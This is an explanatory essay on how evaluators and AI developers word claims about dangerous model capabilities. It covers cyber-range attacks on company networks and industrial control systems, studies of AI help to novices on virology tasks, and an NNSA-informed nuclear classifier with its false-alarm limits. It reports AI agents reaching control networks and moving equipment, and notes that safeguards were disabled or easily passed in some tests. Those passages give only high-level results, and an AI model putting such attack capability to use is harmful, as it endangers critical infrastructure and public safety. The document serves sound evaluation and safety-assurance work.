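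In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview failed to complete Cooling Tower, a cyber range meant to test attacks on industrial control systems. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* cautioned against concluding that the model couldn't attack such systems, because it had got stuck in the ordinary IT part of the range. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.5 also failed there and not on the control system itself. The failures are therefore almost no evidence about how well either model can attack industrial control systems.

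AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview then completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts. A claim that Mythos Preview couldn't complete the task would have been wrong even before Anthropic released a model with a new name. AISI also found that performance was still improving when attempts reached the 100-million-token limit, so a larger token budget might have produced more successes.

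Evaluators could learn more from such a range by starting some runs at later steps, with the earlier ones already done. They could then see what a model can do to the control system even if it fails in the office network.

| Range | What it simulates | Model | Runs completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | A weakly defended company network, 32 steps | Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| | | Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
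| Cooling Tower | An industrial control system, 7 steps | Mythos Preview, April 2026 | None |
| | | Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | A hardened company network | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| | | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| | | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

Claims based on successes need careful wording too. The first two ranges have no active defenders, and models aren't penalized for setting off alerts. AISI therefore said it couldn't tell whether Mythos Preview would be able to attack a well-defended system.

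Zero Energy partly answers that objection, at least for company networks. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), it has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the institute spent five months on it and expected it to last much longer. GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed about 15 hours and $168 of computing. It succeeded in all 12 runs, so its success rate on this range is very probably above 70%. However, every run attacked the same network, so the results don't show how it would do on others.

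### Tests by security companies

Two security companies have tested models on industrial systems more directly. Frenos asked ten models to plan attacks from information about a target. *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* (Sabin, 2026) reports that three models produced a successful plan in about 90% of attempts. Three others that Frenos also considered frontier models succeeded in only 18% to 32% of attempts.

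Frenos didn't name the models, so outsiders can't check the results or find out why they differ so much. Low scores could reflect refusals, a poor fit with the test software or less ability. Frenos's technology chief said the setup was fairly simple and a better one could have given the models more of an advantage. The low scores are therefore weak evidence that any model is safe. The 90% figure is some evidence of ability to plan attacks, though a plan can fail when someone tries to carry it out.

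*AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) reports that the consultancy Booz Allen had AI agents carry out attacks in an isolated laboratory with industrial equipment. The agents met every objective in eight scenarios and moved physical equipment. They went from a foothold at the network's edge to the control network in just over 16 minutes. Because the systems were unfamiliar to the agents, this is a better test than a range built around one known product. It is also strong evidence against assuming that an industrial system is safe from AI because few people know how it works. But a laboratory may lack an old plant's undocumented wiring changes and improvised fixes, which can hinder attackers as well as new engineers.

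### A written virology test and a laboratory trial

Evaluators have a rare chance in biology to compare a written test with practical work. The Virology Capabilities Test covers laboratory methods and troubleshooting but excludes explicitly hazardous material. Virologists wrote the questions, and to answer each one, a person or model must select every correct statement from a list.

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave written biology questions to ten people without a scientific background. They alternated between questions where they could use language models and questions where they had only the internet. On the virology test, they scored 5.1% without models and 27.7% with them. Experts who had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use the internet but not AI scored 22.2%.

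Zhang and colleagues describe novices with models as 4.16 times more accurate across the study's eight benchmarks, but that number is an odds ratio. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, or roughly three and a half times, which is still a large gain.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether models also help in a real laboratory. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use only the internet. The participants worked alone over eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions. They attempted five tasks that resemble parts of the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a gene-delivery virus as a stand-in. The assessors didn't know which group had produced the results.

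| Result | Internet only | With models |
|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test, written (Zhang and colleagues) | 5.1% | 27.7% |
| Core laboratory tasks, all completed (Hong and colleagues) | 6.6% | 5.2% |
| Cell culture alone (Hong and colleagues) | 55.3% | 68.8% |

Only nine people completed the three core tasks, five without models and four with them. The 95% interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so models could have made success much less likely or more than twice as likely. The interval excludes a fivefold gain like the one on the written test.

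Both studies took place in 2025 and used models from the same three developers. Hong and colleagues had picked the models for their results on written biology tests, including the virology test. High written scores therefore did not predict a similarly large gain in completed laboratory work. Subject experts and experienced forecasters did little better at predicting the results, expecting success rates of 12% without models and 27% with them.

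The trial also shows some signs of a smaller benefit. For 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, the completion rate was higher in the group with models. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that models made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the planned comparison.

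Hong and colleagues suggest two explanations for the gap. Experts write the written questions in their own vocabulary, while a novice may not know what to ask or may miss a wrong answer. Collins found the same problem among laser builders when neither teacher nor learner realised what needed explaining. The novices may also have used the models badly, since 40% of those with access never uploaded an image. But people who used the models more did no better in cell culture, so more use alone wouldn't have closed the gap.

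### Whether tacit knowledge still protects against misuse

For decades, many biosecurity researchers have argued that published instructions aren't enough to make a biological weapon, because attackers also need skills they can learn only by practice or from experienced people. If AI can replace those skills, an important protection is disappearing.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that models may already be substantially lowering the barrier of specialised expertise and tacit knowledge. Novices in their study beat experts on questions about practical troubleshooting, which used to require years of training. About 90% of the participants with models gave no sign of difficulty getting past the models' safeguards.

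This position has more support than a written test can show. Experts can explain some tacit knowledge when asked, and a model can answer questions at any hour, whereas an expert might wonder why a stranger wants to know. The laboratory trial also weakens the common assumption that tacit skills are hard to learn without a mentor. Its planners expected novices to find cell culture hard because people traditionally learn it from a mentor, but more than half of the participants managed it with only the internet. Models have also improved a great deal since the summer of 2025.

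The strongest opposing argument draws on the same trial. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory, weeks of time and some of the best models then available, without the usual safety filters, yet about 95% failed to complete the core tasks. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. Watching a person's hands may convey something that text does not. Real work would also be harder in some respects, because participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the tasks into a complete project.

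Neither side can settle the matter with this trial, partly because it was too small. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of completing the core tasks. A new trial would need about 320 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 6.6% to 13.2%.

Some of the failures also came from the models' errors in knowledge and analysis, not from a lack of practical skill. In the cloning task, the models often gave incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong materials, mistakes that a better model might not make. The low completion rate therefore can't be treated entirely as evidence of a tacit barrier. Repeating the study with current models would show how much of the apparent barrier was due to the weakness of the 2025 models. The new study could also train one group to use the models well, since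 a committed attacker would have time to learn.

Whether tacit knowledge is a barrier probably depends on how quickly people and models in a field can learn from their mistakes. Firmware either works on the board or fails, often within seconds, and an agent can try again at once. Mishandled cells may take days to show damage, and the sign can be a slight change in appearance. Booz Allen's agents got quick feedback from industrial equipment, while the laboratory novices mostly didn't. A tacit-knowledge barrier in biology would therefore offer little reassurance about attacks on control systems.

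### When a government agency holds the answers

The relevant knowledge in nuclear weapons work is classified, so an AI developer can't legally look up the correct answers, and the government can't give it a set of questions with answers. Anthropic dealt with this by working with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the US agency responsible for nuclear weapons.

NNSA staff spent a year probing Claude models in a secure environment. The agency then gave Anthropic a list of warning signs that distinguish worrying conversations from ordinary ones about energy, medicine or policy. The list contained only information the agency could share. Anthropic used it to build a classifier, a program that labels conversations as concerning or harmless.

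Anthropic tested the classifier on synthetic prompts it generated from NNSA examples. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that there were more than 300 of these prompts and that using them avoided exposing users' conversations. The agency confirmed whether the classifier's verdicts were right. Many closed engineering domains need the same arrangement, in which the people with the secret knowledge judge the results and release only their verdicts.

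The classifier caught 94.8% of the concerning prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones. Its overall accuracy was 96.2%. These figures reveal the mix of prompts. If *h* is the share that were concerning, then missed prompts account for all the errors:

0.052*h* = 0.038, so *h* ≈ 73%.

With 300 prompts, only about 80 would have been harmless. Even if none of those 80 raised a false alarm, the false alarm rate on similar prompts could still be as high as about 4%.

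Even a much lower false-positive rate would matter in use, because few real conversations are about nuclear weapons. Suppose 100 conversations in a million are concerning and the classifier wrongly flags one harmless conversation in a thousand. It would catch about 95 of the 100 but also flag about 1,000 harmless ones, so more than nine in ten flags would be false.

Anthropic saw false alarms after it began using the classifier on real conversations. When events in the Middle East brought nuclear weapons into the news, the classifier flagged some people who were only discussing those events. A second system, which reviews several flagged conversations together, identified these conversations as harmless. The classifier also caught deliberately worrying prompts from Anthropic's testers, who didn't know it was running. This is encouraging, but Anthropic doesn't say how many such prompts there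 were, so we can't calculate a detection rate.

These results are evidence only of how well one safeguard, a filter, recognises certain requests. They don't measure how much Claude knows about nuclear weapons, so the 94.8% can't support a claim that Claude lacks dangerous knowledge. Anthropic gives no scores from the agency's year of tests.

### What DO-178C and DO-330 require

A company that wants to put a model's code in an aircraft has to support the third claim, that this output is safe to use. DO-178C sorts software into five levels by the worst effect a failure could have, from catastrophic at Level A to no effect on safety at Level E. Level A has 71 objectives, Level C has 62 and Level D has 26.

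The objectives cover planning, requirements, design, code, testing and the control of changes. At Level A, someone other than the author has to do the checking for many of them. Level A tests also have to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. For example, if a program uses a low-flow setpoint only when the flow is low and the transmitter is sound, one pair of tests must isolate the effect of the flow and another the effect of the transmitter.

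None of these objectives depends on who or what wrote the code. A company can use a model as a drafting tool if its engineers verify the result as thoroughly as they would a colleague's work. The model doesn't need official approval, but the company must still do all the required checks.

The position changes if the company wants to skip a check because it trusts the tool. It then has to qualify the tool, which means showing that the tool is dependable enough for that use. DO-178C has rules for choosing one of five qualification levels, and its companion standard, DO-330, sets out the work for each level:

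| How the company uses the model | Qualification level for Level A software |
|---|---|
| Engineers fully verify its code | None needed |
| It writes code that nobody verifies | 1, the strictest |
| It checks code, and the company also drops other checks because of its verdicts | 4 |
| It automates one check and replaces nothing else | 5 |

For Level 1, the company needs evidence of how the tool's makers specified, designed and tested it, much as it would for Level A software. This evidence is very hard to supply for a language model, because no engineer wrote requirements for its individual weights. A score of 99% on coding tasks doesn't provide it. The company would also have to keep the tool under version control, but a cloud model may change without the company's consent.

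Machine-checked proofs may offer an easier route. If a model writes both a program and a proof, the company might qualify only the small program that checks the proof, not the model. DO-333, the formal methods supplement to DO-178C, allows proofs to replace some tests. Engineers would still have to show that the formal specification is right and that the proof applies to the code that runs.

### IEC 61508 and the limits of testing

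IEC 61508 is the general standard for electronic safety systems, such as the system that shuts down a chemical plant in an emergency. It has four safety integrity levels. At level 3, a protective function that is needed only occasionally must have less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing dangerously when called on.

These targets apply to random hardware faults. Software fails because of mistakes in requirements, design or code rather than wear, so the standard sets development and checking methods that become stricter at higher levels. It also divides engineers' offline tools into three classes. A text editor with no influence on the program needs little justification, while a compiler needs much more because its output ends up in the product. A model that writes control code seems to belong with the compiler, although engineers can read and test what it writes.

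These standards cover the process as well as test results, partly because testing alone can take too long. To show by testing alone, with 95% confidence, that a function fails less than once in 1,000 demands, engineers would need about 3,000 realistic demands without a failure. That may be possible for a shutdown function, but the usual target for catastrophic aircraft failures is one in a billion flight hours. Showing this at the same confidence level would take about three billion hours without a failure, or more than 340,000 years on one aircraft.

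A benchmark estimates the share of a model's programs that pass, while the standards concern how one program behaves every time it runs, so a benchmark doesn't measure this kind of failure rate. If a model passed all 276 tasks in the worked example, as many as 1% of its programs could still be bad, even if the tasks were independent and the oracle perfect, and the score wouldn't identify which ones. The score can help a company choose a model to try, but the safety evidence has to come from the program itself and from the way people specified, checked and changed it.

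### The positions of the FAA and EASA

Aviation regulators have begun to adapt their rules to AI. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) published a roadmap on AI safety assurance in 2024. The FAA favours introducing AI gradually, gaining experience where the risk is low, and working within existing safety requirements as far as possible. It also separates AI that stays fixed after training from AI that continues to learn in service, because a regulator can assess a fixed system once but must keep checking one that changes.

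The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published guidance in 2024 for AI that assists people or works in a team with them. EASA asks for "learning assurance", which includes evidence about the training data, the training process and the conditions in which the trained system works. In November 2025, EASA opened a consultation on proposed rules for trustworthy AI.

Both agencies mainly address AI that operates in aircraft or aviation services. When a model only helps write conventional software, the existing rules on software and tools still apply. In either case, a developer cannot substitute a general benchmark score for evidence about the system and its intended use.

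### How developers word their claims

AI developers publish safety frameworks, which define the level of capability that would trigger stronger protections, and system cards, which report the tests run on a particular model. The best-worded claims in these documents and in government evaluations include what they do not cover.

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it said it had not established that the model had crossed its threshold for help with weapons, but it applied the stricter protections because it could no longer rule this out. Zhang and colleagues note that Anthropic's own trials with novices contributed to the decision. Anthropic's wording fits the evidence, because a model may be dangerous even if tests haven't proved it. Applying the protections despite the uncertainty also puts the burden on the developer, which then has a reason to run better tests.

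OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" for cyber capability, the highest level in its framework. In the 2025 version of that framework, a model could reach this level if, for example, it could carry out novel attacks on hardened targets from start to finish when given only a general goal. Constantin reports that AISI considered the Zero Energy results to support OpenAI's rating. The results don't prove it, since one simulated network can't represent every hardened target. AISI had turned off the model's cyber safeguards and said the results don't reflect public use. A claim that the public version is safe would need separate evidence that those safeguards work.

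The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the Virology Capabilities Test as a measure of relevant knowledge, not of the ability to carry out misuse from start to finish. It reports results only for the 107 of the benchmark's 279 questions that don't need an image. Even a perfect score on those would leave the score on the whole benchmark anywhere from 38% to 100%. The 172 missing questions may matter in a laboratory, where people often have to judge what they see.

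AISI's work on how fast cyber capability is advancing includes a good example of a bounded claim. AISI estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take human experts 16 minutes. In the same sentence, it limits the estimate to its testing setup, a budget of 2.5 million tokens per task and tasks similar to those in its collection. It adds that the budget makes models look less capable than they are, so readers can see that the estimate doesn't describe the most the model could do.

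### Rewriting an overbroad claim

After reporting that its nuclear classifier had produced no false alarms on synthetic prompts, Anthropic said this suggested that the system "would not flag legitimate educational, medical, or research discussions as concerning". That goes further than the test, which had few harmless prompts and no real discussions. A better version would be:

> We tested the classifier alone on more than 300 synthetic prompts. The NNSA confirmed which ones were harmless, about a quarter of the total, and the classifier flagged none of those. On similar prompts, the false alarm rate could still be as high as about 4%. We have not yet measured the rate in real conversations.

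This version names the population (a certain mix of synthetic prompts), the context (the classifier without a second review), the oracle (the NNSA) and the uncertainty (up to about 4%). It is less impressive than the original, but it is consistent with the false alarms about news from the Middle East.
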